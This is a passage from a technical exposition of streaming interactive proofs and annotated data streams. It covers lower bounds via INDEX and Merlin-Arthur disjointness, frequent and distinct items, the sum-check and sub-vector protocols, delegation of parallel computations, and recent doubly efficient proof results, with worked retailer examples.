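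The retailer could use an inner product to calculate what its past sales would have earned at next year's prices. If the price list were known in advance, one running total would be enough. But when the list arrives after the sales, the problem is at least as hard as INDEX, because with a price of 1 for blue jeans and 0 for everything else, the inner product is the number of blue jeans sold.

The prover can also handle both lists with one polynomial, the sum over all columns of the product of the two lists' extensions. The verifier evaluates both extensions at the same secret point, keeping two numbers for each column. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove more generally that, for $\ell$ lists and any polynomial $g$ of total degree $d$, the verifier can check the sum of $g$ over all positions from one message, with an annotation of order $dh$ numbers and a memory of order $\ell v$.

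One use of this is to check whether a set $A$ lies inside a set $B$ when the elements of both arrive in any order. If each set is represented by a list of 0s and 1s, the squared differences between the lists add up to the number of elements in exactly one of the sets. This equals $|B| - |A|$ only if every element of $A$ is in $B$.

### Frequent items, with proof that none is missing

The retailer may want to know which products make up more than 1% of its sales. The company can list them, and the verifier can check each listed count with the INDEX scheme. But the company could still leave a product off the list. In the scheme by Chakrabarti and colleagues, the company must account for every product, but it can handle unpopular products in groups, which keeps the proof short.

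Take eight products with the counts 2, 3, 9, 4, 1, 3, 2 and 0, and ask which of them make up more than a quarter of the 24 sales, that is, more than 6. Build a binary tree with the products as its leaves, and give each node the total of the counts below it. The pairs have totals 5, 13, 4 and 2, the two halves have 18 and 6, and the root has 24. The prover reports four totals:

- 5 for products 1 and 2 together
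- 9 for product 3
- 4 for product 4
- 6 for products 5 to 8 together

These groups cover all eight products. No count is negative, so a group with a total of at most 6 cannot contain a product with a count above 6. Product 3 is therefore the only frequent item. The prover could hide it inside a larger group only by misreporting that group's total.

In general, let the threshold be a fraction $\varphi$ of the stream. The prover reports every frequent item and every node whose total is at or below the threshold but whose parent's total is above it. The totals on each level add up to $m$, so fewer than $1/\varphi$ nodes on a level can exceed $\varphi m$, and the prover reports only children of these nodes on the next level. For a million products and a threshold of 1%, the tree has 20 levels below the root, and the list has fewer than 4,000 entries. The prover lists the groups from left to right,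 so the verifier can check that each begins where the previous one ended.

The verifier can check all the reported totals together, which saves the prover from replaying a block for each entry on its list, as block fingerprints of the node totals would require. The verifier treats the tree's totals as one long list and evaluates the list's polynomial extension at the secret point. When a product is sold, it updates one number for each node above that product. It then asks for the sum of the squared differences between the reported and true totals, over the reported nodes only. This is another sum of a polynomial over several lists, so the prover can prove its value with one polynomial. The sum is zero only if every reported total is right. The whole scheme takes about $\varphi^{-1} \log^2 n + h \log n$ bits of annotation and $v \log n$ bits of memory.

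A prover that knows the stream in advance can announce the groups before the stream begins, and the verifier then needs only one counter per group. Choosing the groups more carefully shortens the list to order $1/\varphi$ entries, so the annotation and the memory each take about $\varphi^{-1} \log n$ bits.

### Distinct items and the degree problem

A *frequency-based function* is any sum $\sum_j g(f_j)$, where $g$ turns each count into a number. The sum is a frequency moment when $g(x) = x^k$, and it is the number of distinct items, $F_0$, when $g(0) = 0$ and $g(x) = 1$ for every other count. Other choices of $g$ count the products that sold exactly once, or those that sold between 10 and 20 times. The prover can also use a frequency-based function to prove the largest count in the stream. It names a product, proves that its count is $\ell$, and then proves that the number of products with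 a count above $\ell$ is zero.

The grid scheme needs $g$ to be a polynomial, since the verifier has to apply it to the extended values. Some polynomial always agrees with $g$ on the counts from 0 to $m$, but its degree can be as high as $m$. For counting distinct items, the degree is exactly $m$, because subtracting 1 from the polynomial gives a nonzero polynomial with $m$ roots. The degree of $s$ can then reach $m(h-1)$. In the twelve-product example, the prover might have to send 77 coefficients, so it would be better to send the 12 counts themselves.

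The degree can be much lower if all the counts are small, so Chakrabarti and colleagues handle the large ones separately. Suppose the retailer has a billion products and a billion sales. At most a million products can have sold 1,000 times or more. The prover lists these with their exact counts. The verifier checks the counts, applies $g$ to them directly, and subtracts their contributions from its stored numbers. Every remaining count is below 1,000, so a polynomial of degree 999 can represent $g$. On a grid with 1,000 rows and a million columns, $s$ has degree just under a million. The list, the polynomial and the verifier's memory each hold about a million numbers, or $n^{2/3}$. For $F_2$, a square grid needs only about 32,000 numbers in memory and twice as many in the annotation.

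These choices are the best this method allows. Lowering the threshold would give the prover more products to list, while raising it would increase the degree of $g$. Fewer rows would shorten the polynomial but add columns, which require more memory. The calculation assumes that the stream's length is of the same order as $n$, and much shorter streams allow more efficient schemes.

An online prover also has to show that its list is complete. If it left out a product that sold 5,000 times, the polynomial for $g$ would take an arbitrary value at that count and the total would be wrong. The original online scheme used the witness tree for this, which made it slightly less efficient than the prescient one. In the simpler scheme of *New Verification Schemes for Frequency-Based Functions on Data Streams*, the verifier finds the popular products itself, using a standard streaming algorithm by Misra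 and Gries.

The Misra-Gries algorithm keeps $c$ counters, each labelled with a product. A sale of a labelled product adds 1 to its counter. A sale of any other product takes a free counter if there is one. If there is none, the algorithm ignores the sale, subtracts 1 from every counter, and frees those that reach zero. Each subtraction step cancels $c + 1$ sales, the new one and one from each counter, so it can happen at most $m/(c+1)$ times. A product without a counter at the end therefore sold at most $m/(c+1)$ times. With a million counters and a billion sales, that is fewer than 1,000 times. The counters do not contain exact counts, but the prover can supply those, and the verifier checks them with the same sum of squared differences as before. The algorithm uses no randomness, so the prover can run it too and knows which products the verifier will ask about.

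This scheme takes $n^{2/3} \log n$ bits each of annotation and memory, as little as the best known prescient scheme, but it improved only the logarithmic factor. Ghosh and Shah (2024), in *New Lower Bounds in Merlin-Arthur Communication and Graph Streaming Verification*, mention no better one-message scheme for distinct items. Gur and Raz reach about $\sqrt{n}$, but in their model the verifier first sends the prover random coins.

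The verifier also needs less annotation and memory if a few products dominate sales, as often happens in practice. Chakrabarti and colleagues consider streams in which the $i$th most popular item has a count of at most $m/i^z$. For $z$ between 1 and 2, annotation and memory fall to about $n^{2/(2+z)}$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ for $z = 2$.

### Why seeing the future does not help with totals

An online scheme for distinct items might also reach $\sqrt{n}$, unless someone proves a lower bound that rules it out. The bound from INDEX applies only to online annotation, and the median shows how much a prover can gain by seeing the whole stream in advance. For totals, Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that $hv$ must be of order $n$ even with such a prover.

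Their proof uses *Merlin-Arthur communication*, a model that Babai, Frankl and Simon introduced in 1986. Alice and Bob each hold an input. Merlin, who has seen both inputs, sends them a message, and they then talk to each other, using coins that Merlin has not seen, to decide whether to believe him. In the *set disjointness* problem, each of the two inputs is a set of numbers between 1 and $n$, and Merlin wants to convince Alice and Bob that the sets have no element in common. (He could easily prove the opposite by naming a common element.)

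Any scheme for $F_2$ gives Alice and Bob a protocol for disjointness. Alice runs the verifier on her set and sends the contents of its memory to Bob, who continues with his set. Merlin provides the annotation, which may be prescient because he knows both sets. If the sets are disjoint, every count is 0 or 1 and $F_2$ equals the length of the stream. Each common element raises $F_2$ by 2 above that length. The same reduction works for higher moments, distinct items, and finding the items that occur more than once.

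Klauck had proved that disjointness is hard in this model, and Chakrabarti and colleagues extended his result to more than two players. The proof uses *rectangles*, each of which contains every pairing of a set from some collection for Alice with a set from some collection for Bob. If Alice and Bob toss no coins and exchange $c$ bits, their conversation divides all possible pairs of sets into at most $2^c$ rectangles, and they give the same answer for every pair in a rectangle. Razborov found a way to choose the two sets at random so that they are disjoint half of the time and no large rectangle consists almost entirely of disjoint pairs. In a version by Alon, Matias and Szegedy, the total probability of the intersecting pairs in any rectangle is at least 18% of that of the disjoint pairs, minus a term that is exponentially small in $n$.

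Suppose now that Merlin's message has $h$ bits and that Alice and Bob exchange $v$.

1. For each disjoint pair, some message from Merlin makes them answer correctly with probability at least 2/3. There are only $2^h$ messages, so one of them works for at least a fraction $2^{-h}$ of the disjoint pairs, weighted by probability. Fix that message, and Merlin has no further part in the protocol.
2. Alice and Bob repeat their conversation on the order of $h$ times and take the majority answer. This lowers their error to $2^{-2h}$, both on the disjoint pairs for which the message works and on every intersecting pair. They now exchange on the order of $hv$ bits.
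3. Fix their coins as well. The rectangles in which they answer "disjoint" contain disjoint pairs with a total probability of order $2^{-h}$. If the exponentially small terms can be ignored, these rectangles must also contain intersecting pairs with a probability of order $2^{-h}$. But Alice and Bob are wrong about all of those, and their error is only of order $2^{-2h}$.

The contradiction disappears only if the small terms add up to a non-negligible amount. Each is exponentially small in $n$, so there must be exponentially many rectangles, and hence $hv = \Omega(n)$. The bound holds even if Merlin is prescient, because the proof never restricts what his message may depend on.

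The grid scheme for exact frequency moments is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors. Less is known about approximate moments. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that approximating $F_k$ to within a constant factor requires $hv$ of order at least $n^{1-5/k}$, which is useful only for $k$ above 5. Streaming algorithms with no prover use about $n^{1-2/k}$ bits of memory, and Chakrabarti and colleagues list the gap between the two as an open problem.

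### Hard functions that nobody can name

For most functions, no scheme with a single message from the prover can keep both the annotation and the verifier's memory much smaller than the data. Chakrabarti and colleagues take this result from Aaronson and Wigderson, who proved it with a counting argument for an input split between Alice and Bob.

Most yes-or-no functions of two $N$-bit inputs have no sublinear scheme, online or prescient, because there are far more functions than protocols with sublinear communication. Each function is a table with $2^{2N}$ entries, one for each pair of inputs. A protocol with $h$ bits from Merlin and $v$ bits from Alice to Bob can also be written as two tables. One gives Bob's answer for each of his $2^N$ inputs and each of the $2^{h+v}$ combinations of messages he might receive. The other gives Alice's messages and is no larger. Coin tosses multiply the size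 by a factor of order $N$, because a well-chosen list of that many coin sequences works nearly as well as all of them. The whole protocol therefore takes about $N \cdot 2^{N+h+v}$ bits to describe. If $h + v$ falls short of $N$ by much more than $\log N$, this description is far shorter than the function's own table, so such protocols can compute only a tiny fraction of all functions.

The argument does not identify a specific function that needs more than order $\sqrt{n}$ bits. Finding one is the open problem from Thaler's survey, and it was still unsolved in 2024, according to Ghosh and Shah. In August 2026, *Pseudodeterminism and MA != NP^BPP in Communication Complexity* reported that no explicit function has a proven Merlin-Arthur lower bound above order $\sqrt{N}$, despite forty years of work on Merlin-Arthur protocols. Disjointness can't be such a function, because Aaronson and Wigderson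 found a protocol for it that uses only about $\sqrt{N}$ bits.

Like the INDEX proof, the disjointness proof cannot give more than a square-root lower bound, because it bounds only the product $hv$, and that bound cannot exceed order $N$. This also explains why the annotation and memory needed to count distinct items are still unsettled between $\sqrt{n}$ and $n^{2/3}$. Ghosh and Shah note that all known lower bounds for annotated streams come from communication problems. Proving an $n^{2/3}$ bound for distinct items this way would also give the first explicit communication problem with a lower bound above the square root. A better scheme would settle the question without such a breakthrough, but nobody has found one.

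Ghosh and Shah do prove a lower bound above the square root, but for a different measure, the total number of bits Merlin and Alice must send if Merlin's help is to shorten Alice's message at all. In their *Equals-Index* problem, Alice has $p$ strings of $q$ bits each, and Bob has one string and a position $j$ and wants to know whether his string equals her $j$th. If $p$ is at least of order $\log q$, Alice can solve this without Merlin by sending a short random summary of each string, about $p$ bits in total.

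Suppose Merlin could reduce Alice's message to well below $p$ bits by sending on the order of $q$ bits. Then Alice and Bob could solve INDEX on a list of $pq$ bits by having Merlin replay the block that contains the requested bit, which takes $q$ bits, and using the Equals-Index protocol to check the replay. The product of annotation and memory would be well below $pq$, which the INDEX bound rules out. Shortening Alice's message substantially therefore takes more than order $q$ bits of help, and $q$ can be exponentially larger than $p$. For suitable $p$ and $q$, Alice alone needs only about $\log N$ bits for an input of $N$ bits, while any protocol that improves on this needs more than order $N/\log N$ bits in total.

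The same happens with distinct items if the stream allows deletions and the counts can be enormous. Alice reads each of her strings as a number and inserts one more than that many copies of the corresponding item. Bob deletes copies of item $j$ in the same way, and the item disappears exactly if the two strings are equal. Without a prover, a verifier can still count the distinct items in about $n$ bits, up to logarithmic factors, by keeping a counter modulo a random prime for each item. To use substantially less memory, a verifier needs an annotation at least as long as the largest possible count written in binary. For sales figures that is only a few dozen bits, so the bound hardly matters in practice. It becomes severe only when the counts have more digits than any fixed power of $n$, because every scheme that saves memory then needs an annotation longer than any fixed power of $n$. The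 $n^{2/3}$ scheme avoids this because it assumes a stream whose length is of order $n$.

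## Checking through many rounds of questions

In the one-message scheme for $F_2$, the verifier keeps a number for every column of the grid, because the prover's polynomial covers only the rows and the verifier has to add up the columns itself. The prover could handle the columns too, but only if it knew the secret row position $r$, and a prover that knows $r$ before it sends its first polynomial can cheat. With more rounds, the verifier can reveal $r$ after the prover has sent its polynomial for the rows. The prover then sends a polynomial for the columns, which the verifier checks at a column position it has kept secret.

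The same step works in any number of dimensions. Cormode and colleagues arrange the $n$ counts in a cube with $\log_2 n$ dimensions and sides of length 2, so that each dimension corresponds to one binary digit of the product number. The verifier then needs to store only about $\log_2 n$ numbers.

### One number for the whole stream

Take four products, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with the counts $a = (1, 2, 3, 0)$. Let $x$ stand for the first digit and $y$ for the second. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable takes these four values at the corners of the square:

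$$f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y - 4xy .$$

For instance, $f(1, 0) = 3$, the count of product 10. This is again a low-degree extension of the data, now in two variables.

Suppose the verifier has picked the secret point $(3, 5)$ and works modulo the prime 10,007. By the end of the stream it needs $f(3, 5) = 1 + 6 + 5 - 60 = -48$. It can compute this without storing any counts, because the same polynomial can also take the form

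$$f(x, y) = a_{00}(1-x)(1-y) + a_{01}(1-x)y + a_{10}\,x(1-y) + a_{11}\,xy .$$

At $(3, 5)$ the four counts have the weights 8, −10, −12 and 15. The verifier starts at 0, adds 8 for every sale of product 00, subtracts 10 for every sale of 01, subtracts 12 for every sale of 10 and adds 15 for every sale of 11. One sale of 00, two of 01 and three of 10 give $8 - 20 - 36 = -48$, whatever order they arrive in. The method works because the extension is a *linear* function of the data, a sum of the counts with weights that depend only on the secret point.

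With $d = \log_2 n$ digits and a secret point $(r_1, \dots, r_d)$, an item with the digits $v_1, \dots, v_d$ has the weight

$$\prod_{j=1}^{d} \bigl( v_j r_j + (1 - v_j)(1 - r_j) \bigr) .$$

The verifier can compute this in about $\log n$ steps. It stores the $d$ secret coordinates and one running value, or 21 numbers for a million products.

To check $F_2$, the two parties need a polynomial whose values at the corners are the squares of the counts, here 1, 4, 9 and 0. Cormode and colleagues use $f^2$, the square of the extension of the counts. The verifier obtains its value at the secret point by squaring the number it has stored, which gives $(-48)^2 = 2304$. The extension of the list of squares has the same values at the corners, but the verifier could not keep its value at the secret point up to date without knowing how many times each product had already been sold. The first sale of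 a product raises the square of its count by 1, while the third raises it by 5, from 4 to 9. The extension of the squares has a different value at the secret point, −140, but $F_2$ depends only on the values at the corners. The disadvantage of $f^2$ is that it has degree 2 in each variable rather than 1, so the prover sends one more coefficient in every round.

### The conversation

After the stream, the parties run the *sum-check protocol* of Lund and others, in which a prover shows that a polynomial's values at the corners of a cube add up to a claimed total. For the four products it goes as follows:

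1. The prover claims that $F_2 = 14$ and sends $g_1(X) = f(X, 0)^2 + f(X, 1)^2 = 5 - 4X + 8X^2$. The verifier checks that the degree is at most 2 and that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 5 + 9 = 14$.
2. The verifier reveals $x = 3$ and computes $g_1(3) = 65$. The prover now has to show that $f(3, 0)^2 + f(3, 1)^2 = 65$.
3. The prover sends $g_2(Y) = f(3, Y)^2 = (7 - 11Y)^2$. The verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 49 + 16 = 65$.
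4. The verifier evaluates $g_2$ at its other secret coordinate, $y = 5$, and gets $(-48)^2$. This matches the square of its stored number, so it accepts 14.

Each round replaces a claim about a sum over corners with a claim about a sum over half as many. After $d$ rounds, the claim is about the value at a single point, which the verifier already has.

The honest prover's work also halves from round to round. Once $x$ is fixed at 3, the prover can replace the counts 1 and 3 by $-2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 3 = 7$, and the counts 2 and 0 by $-2 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 0 = -4$. These two values, $f(3, 0)$ and $f(3, 1)$, are all it needs for the next round. The total work is of order $n + n/2 + n/4 + \dots$, which is less than $2n$. Computing $F_2$ from the counts without a proof also takes order $n$ steps.

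### What happens to a false claim

Suppose the prover claims that $F_2 = 15$. The true $g_1$ has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 14, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, say $5 - 3X + 8X^2$, whose values 5 and 10 add up to 15. The verifier then reveals $x = 3$, where the false polynomial equals 68 and the true $g_1$ equals 65.

The prover must now defend a sum of 68. If it sent the true polynomial, $(7 - 11Y)^2$, the verifier would find a sum of 65 and reject. So it sends another false polynomial, $49 - 151Y + 121Y^2$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 49 and 19. At $y = 5$ this polynomial equals 2319, but the verifier's stored number gives 2304, so the verifier rejects. The claim was wrong by 1 at the start, by 3 after one round and by 15 at the end.

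The prover escapes only if a false claim turns into a true one along the way. In the first round, the false and true polynomials differ by $X$, which is zero only at $X = 0$. If the secret $x$ had been 0, the prover could have continued honestly from there and had 15 accepted. A cleverer cheat could choose a difference with two roots, but no more than two, since both polynomials have degree at most 2. A false claim therefore becomes true with probability at most $2/p$ in each round, and over the whole conversation with probability at most

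$$\frac{2 \log_2 n}{p} .$$

In the example this is 4/10,007, or about one in 2,500. (Cormode and colleagues state a slightly looser bound of $4 \log_2 n / p$, which makes no practical difference.)

The bound depends on the order of the messages. A prover that knew $x = 3$ from the start could send $2 + 6X + 5X^2$ in the first round. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 13, which add up to 15, and its value at 3 is 65, which matches the true polynomial. The prover could then answer the remaining rounds honestly, and the verifier would accept the wrong total. For the same reason, the verifier cannot safely reuse its secret point for a later question.

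### The price of fewer messages

For $n = 2^{30}$, about a billion products, the one-message scheme on a square grid needs 32,768 numbers in memory and an annotation of the same order. The full conversation takes 30 rounds. The prover sends three numbers in each round, and the verifier keeps 31 numbers in memory.

The retailer with a million products and ten billion sales can use the prime $2^{127} - 1$ as before. Its summary for $F_2$ shrinks from 16 kilobytes to 336 bytes, and the company's proof shrinks from 32 kilobytes to 960 bytes, spread over 20 rounds. If the company claims a false value, the retailer accepts it with probability below $10^{-36}$.

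Thirty exchanges may be inconvenient if replies are slow. The parties can send fewer messages by using a cube with fewer dimensions and longer sides. With three dimensions of length $n^{1/3}$, the prover sends a polynomial for the first dimension, receives the first secret coordinate from the verifier, and sends a polynomial for the second dimension, which makes three messages in all. The verifier adds up the third dimension itself, as it did with the columns of the grid, so it keeps $n^{1/3}$ values. In general, $k$ messages from the prover and $k - 1$ replies reduce the verifier's memory and the length of each message to about $n^{1/(k+1)}$. Chakrabarti and colleagues count every message as a round, so they call these $(2k - 1)$-round protocols.

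For $F_2$ with $n = 2^{30}$, the choices include:

| Messages in total | Length of each side | Numbers the verifier keeps | Numbers the prover sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 32,769 | 65,535 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 1,026 | 4,094 |
| 7 | 64 | 68 | 508 |
| 17 | 8 | 17 | 135 |
| 59 | 2 | 31 | 90 |

The bottom row is the full conversation, in which the prover handles the last dimension too. The prover's second message saves the most by far, and going beyond 17 messages saves hardly anything more. As $n$ grows, order $\log n / \log \log n$ messages are enough for a cost polynomial in $\log n$. Klauck and Prakash claimed that no protocol can improve on this tradeoff between messages and cost, but their argument covers only verifiers whose messages do not depend on the data or the question.

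### Other totals from the same conversation

For the $k$th frequency moment, the parties use $f^k$ in place of $f^2$. The prover sends $k + 1$ coefficients per round, and the verifier still stores only one value besides the secret point. The parties can adapt the one-message scheme for the inner product of two lists in the same way, with the verifier storing one value for each list.

A *range sum* is the total for all items between two limits, such as the sales of products numbered 300,000 to 499,999. It equals the inner product of the counts with a list that has a 1 at each position in the range and a 0 elsewhere. The verifier can construct this list once it knows the range, but adding up 200,000 weights one by one would be slow.

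In the four-product example, the range from 00 to 01 has the weights 8 and −10, which add up to −2. This equals $1 - x$ at $x = 3$, because the second digit can be 0 or 1 and its factors $1 - y$ and $y$ add up to 1. Whenever a range consists of all numbers that begin with certain digits, the factors of the later digits add up to 1 in the same way, so the verifier multiplies only the factors of the fixed digits. Any range splits into at most about $2 \log_2 n$ such blocks, so the verifier needs on the order of $\log^2 n$ steps.

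### Looking up single counts and ranges

Sometimes the retailer wants the counts themselves rather than a total. For such questions Cormode and colleagues devised the *sub-vector protocol*, which returns any stretch of the frequency vector. It uses a binary tree with the counts as its leaves and a secret random multiplier for each level. A node on level $j$ combines the values of its left and right children as

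$$v = v_L + r_j v_R .$$

If the counts are 2, 3, 8, 1, 7, 6, 4, 3 and the multipliers are $r_1 = 2$, $r_2 = 3$ and $r_3 = 5$, the pairs have the values 8, 10, 19 and 10, the two halves have 38 and 49, and the root has $38 + 5 \cdot 49 = 283$. The verifier stores only the root and the multipliers. It can update the root after each sale by multiplying together the multipliers for the levels where the path from the root to the product sold turns right, then adding the result to the root. A sale of the sixth product adds $5 \cdot 2 = 10$.

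Suppose the verifier asks for the third to fifth counts.

1. The prover sends 8, 1 and 7, and also the sixth count, 6, which the verifier needs to complete a pair.
2. The verifier reveals $r_1 = 2$ and computes the values 10 and 19 for the two middle pairs. The prover sends the values of the outer pairs, 8 and 10.
3. The verifier computes $8 + 3 \cdot 10 = 38$ and $19 + 3 \cdot 10 = 49$ for the two halves, and then 283 for the root. This matches the stored number, so it accepts.

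If the prover had known $r_1$ in advance, it could have replaced the counts 8 and 1 with 10 and 0, since $10 + 2 \cdot 0$ is also 10. But it has to send the counts before it learns $r_1$, and a false pair gives the right value for at most one choice of $r_1$. The prover could try to compensate on the next level by misreporting a neighbouring node, but it would then have to guess $r_2$. A false answer therefore reaches the root undetected with probability at most $\log_2 n / p$.

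The verifier stores about $\log n$ numbers, and the communication is of order $\log n$ plus the number of nonzero counts in the answer. For the blue-jeans question with a million products and the prime $2^{61} - 1$, the summary takes 168 bytes, and the company sends 21 numbers, another 168 bytes. The one-message scheme needed about 800 bytes of memory and 50 kilobytes from the company.

This protocol also covers several standard database queries. In a key-value store, a customer looks up the value stored under a key. The verifier adds 1 to every value when it is inserted, so a 0 at query time means the key does not exist. To find the largest item no greater than $q$, the prover names a candidate, and the parties check that the range from the candidate to $q$ contains a 1 followed only by zeros. This proves the prover has not skipped a closer item, and the zeros add no communication.

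The combining rule $(1 - r_j) v_L + r_j v_R$ works equally well and makes the root equal to the low-degree extension at the secret point. The retailer can therefore store a single summary and decide after the stream whether to ask for one count or a total.

If the tree also records the total below each node, the prover can list the frequent items and prove that none is missing. For a threshold of $\varphi$, the list has about $\varphi^{-1} \log n$ entries, but the verifier still needs only order $\log n$ numbers in memory. The prover repeats each level's list in the next round, so the verifier can compare fingerprints instead of storing the list.

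This helps with counting distinct items, where the prover again lists the popular products separately to keep the degree low. Cormode and colleagues set the threshold for popular products at $\sqrt{n}$ sales, so polynomials of degree about $\sqrt{n}$ are enough for the sum-check. As the prover lists each popular product, the verifier subtracts that product's contribution from its stored number and then forgets the product. With a billion products and a billion sales, each party in the one-message scheme handled about a million numbers. With many rounds, the prover still sends at least that many, at about 33,000 coefficients in each of 30 rounds, but the verifier stores only on the order of a hundred numbers. Thaler reports that Klauck and Prakash later made the communication polylogarithmic too (at most a fixed power of $\log n$), while keeping the number of rounds logarithmic.

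### A protocol for every parallel computation

All these protocols depend on finding a suitable polynomial for the problem. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first published in 2008) presents a general method for any computation written as an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates form layers, with the data at the bottom and the answer at the top.

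The prover starts with a claim about the answer and reduces it to a claim about the layer below, then the one below that, until only a claim about the data is left. Let $V_i$ be the low-degree extension of the gate values in layer $i$, counting from the top. For any point $z$,

$$V_i(z) = \sum_{b, c} \Bigl[ A_i(z, b, c)\bigl(V_{i+1}(b) + V_{i+1}(c)\bigr) + M_i(z, b, c)\, V_{i+1}(b)\, V_{i+1}(c) \Bigr],$$

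where $b$ and $c$ run over the binary labels of the gates in the next layer. The polynomial $A_i$ extends the function that is 1 if gate $z$ adds the outputs of gates $b$ and $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $M_i$ does the same for multiplication. The right-hand side is a sum of a polynomial's values over the corners of a cube, so the parties can run a sum-check on it. That leaves the verifier with claims about $V_{i+1}$ at two random points. The prover sends the polynomial's values along the line through both, and the verifier picks a random point on this line. A single claim about $V_{i+1}$ remains, and the next iteration starts from there.

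The last claim is about the extension of the data at a random point. The point depends only on the verifier's coin tosses, so the verifier can choose it before the stream begins. Cormode and colleagues, who credit Guy Rothblum with this observation, used it to turn the method into a streaming interactive proof. The verifier tracks the extension at that point during the stream, as it does for $F_2$.

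According to *Streaming Verification in Data Analysis* (2015), checking a circuit with $S$ gates and $d$ layers takes on the order of $d \log S$ rounds, with a constant number of field elements in each, and about $\log n$ field elements of memory. The circuit's wiring must follow a regular pattern so that the verifier can evaluate $A_i$ and $M_i$ efficiently.

The method is therefore efficient when the circuit has few layers. The class *NC* consists of the problems that have circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, or equivalently, those that a computer with polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time. It includes computing determinants and matrix inverses, and finding shortest paths and minimum spanning trees. For all of these problems, the verifier's memory and the communication are polylogarithmic, and soundness holds even against provers with unlimited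 computing power.

A protocol designed for a specific problem can still need far fewer rounds. Any circuit for $F_2$ needs at least about $\log n$ layers, because the answer depends on every count, so the general method takes on the order of $\log^2 n$ rounds. For a billion products, that is about 900 rounds, compared with 30 for the direct sum-check. For a terabyte of data, Cormode and colleagues estimate about 40 rounds for the direct method and thousands for the general one.

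In earlier general-purpose proofs, the honest prover usually needed more than polynomial time. Goldwasser and colleagues designed proofs in which it needs only polynomial time, and the verifier's running time is nearly linear in the length of the data. They call this prover a "muggle", a person without magical powers.

### Beyond NC

Computations that have to proceed step by step have deep circuits, so the general method takes too many rounds. One solution is to require soundness only against provers with realistic computing power. Cormode and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, every problem in NP has a protocol that uses polylogarithmic memory and about $\log n$ machine words of communication. Gertner, Kannan and Viswanathan proved their 2002 theorem without such an assumption, but its annotation could be far longer than the data.

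The protocol, which adapts a construction by Kilian, relies on *probabilistically checkable proofs*, which are so redundant that reading a few randomly chosen bits is enough to detect an error. The verifier sends the prover a hash function, assuming that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The prover writes out the long proof, hashes it into a tree and sends only the root. The verifier then asks for a few bits of the proof, and the prover sends them along with the hashes on their paths to the root. The prover cannot change the proof after seeing the verifier's choice unless it can break the hash function. To check the bits, the verifier also needs a few values of the data's low-degree extension, which it has tracked during the stream.

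Cormode and colleagues do not consider this practical, partly because the prover may have to solve an NP-hard problem just to find the answer. The approach has proved useful elsewhere, when the prover already knows a proof of the statement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that SNARKs, the descendants of Kilian's and Micali's protocols, are already in wide use.

The classical result that needs no cryptographic assumptions is the theorem IP = PSPACE, from the early 1990s. *PSPACE* is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length $n$, and it contains both NC and NP. The theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, but the honest prover may need far more time than the computation itself. If the computation uses $S$ bits of memory, the prover's running time is at least exponential in $S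 \log S$, even if the computation finishes quickly.

A proof is *doubly efficient* if the honest prover needs only time polynomial in the running time $T$ of the computation, while the verifier needs much less than $T$. Researchers have gradually increased how large $T$ can be while the verifier still runs in time polynomial in $n$. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum covered polynomial-space computations with $T$ up to $n^{(\log n)^\delta}$ for a small constant $\delta$. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai, 2025) raised the limit to $n^{O(\sqrt{\log n / \log\log n})}$, with a prover whose running time exceeds that of the computation by only a factor polynomial in $n$. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reached $T = n^{O(\log n)}$ with a prover that runs in time polynomial in $T$.

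Their protocol cuts a long computation into many shorter ones, each starting from the memory state in which the previous one ended. If the final answer is false, at least one of the shorter computations must be wrong, but a verifier that checked a random few would probably miss it. So the prover must first send checksums of all the intermediate states. These restrict its later answers so that a single error forces many others, and a small random sample is likely to include one. The verifier repeats the procedure on the sampled computations until the remaining ones are short enough to check.

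The theorem still does not give doubly efficient proofs for all of PSPACE, since a computation with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, far more than $n^{O(\log n)}$. It also limits the verifier's time rather than its memory. A polynomial-time verifier can store the whole input and reread it, so the theorem alone does not give the retailer a proof it could check after seeing its sales once.

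## Protocols of two or three messages with private questions

With only a few messages, the sum-check protocol still needs communication and memory that add up to a fixed root of $n$. The lower bound that Klauck and Prakash published in 2013 seemed to make this unavoidable, even for looking up a single entry of a list.

But the proof assumes that the verifier's messages do not depend on its input, as Chakrabarti and colleagues point out in *Verifiable Stream Computation and Arthur-Merlin Communication*. Every earlier protocol satisfied this assumption, since the verifier revealed only random numbers that it had picked before the stream. If the verifier's message may depend on the question, two messages and about $\log n \log\log n$ bits are enough to look up an entry. An earlier version of the paper, *On Interactivity in Arthur-Merlin Communication and Stream Computation*, calls this result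 "very unexpected".

### Where the lower bound uses the assumption

The proof extends the argument for one-message schemes, in which Alice holds the list, Bob holds the position, and Bob replaces the prover by trying every possible annotation. Suppose that the verifier now sends one message, which depends only on its coins, and the prover replies with $h$ bits. Alice and Bob can still do without the prover:

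1. Alice tosses the verifier's coins and works out which message it would send.
2. She draws on the order of $h$ further sets of coins that lead to the same message. For each set, she runs the verifier on her list and sends Bob the coins and the contents of the verifier's memory.
3. Bob tries all $2^h$ replies the prover could give to that message. He answers 1 if some reply makes most of the copies output 1.

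All the copies must have the same message because the prover sees that message before choosing its reply. Alice sends on the order of $hv$ bits, so $hv$ must be at least of order $n$ for INDEX, just as in a one-message scheme. Each further exchange between verifier and prover adds a factor of $h$. With $k$ exchanges the bound is $h^k v = \Omega(n)$, so $h$ and $v$ cannot both be well below $n^{1/(k+1)}$.

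Alice does not know the position, so she can carry out the first step only if the verifier's message does not depend on it. Bob could work out the message himself and send her suitable coins, but then he would speak first, which makes INDEX easy even without a prover.

### A line through the question

Chakrabarti and colleagues call their method the *polynomial evaluation protocol*. They adapted it from Raz's result on interactive proofs in which the verifier receives random advice that the prover cannot see.

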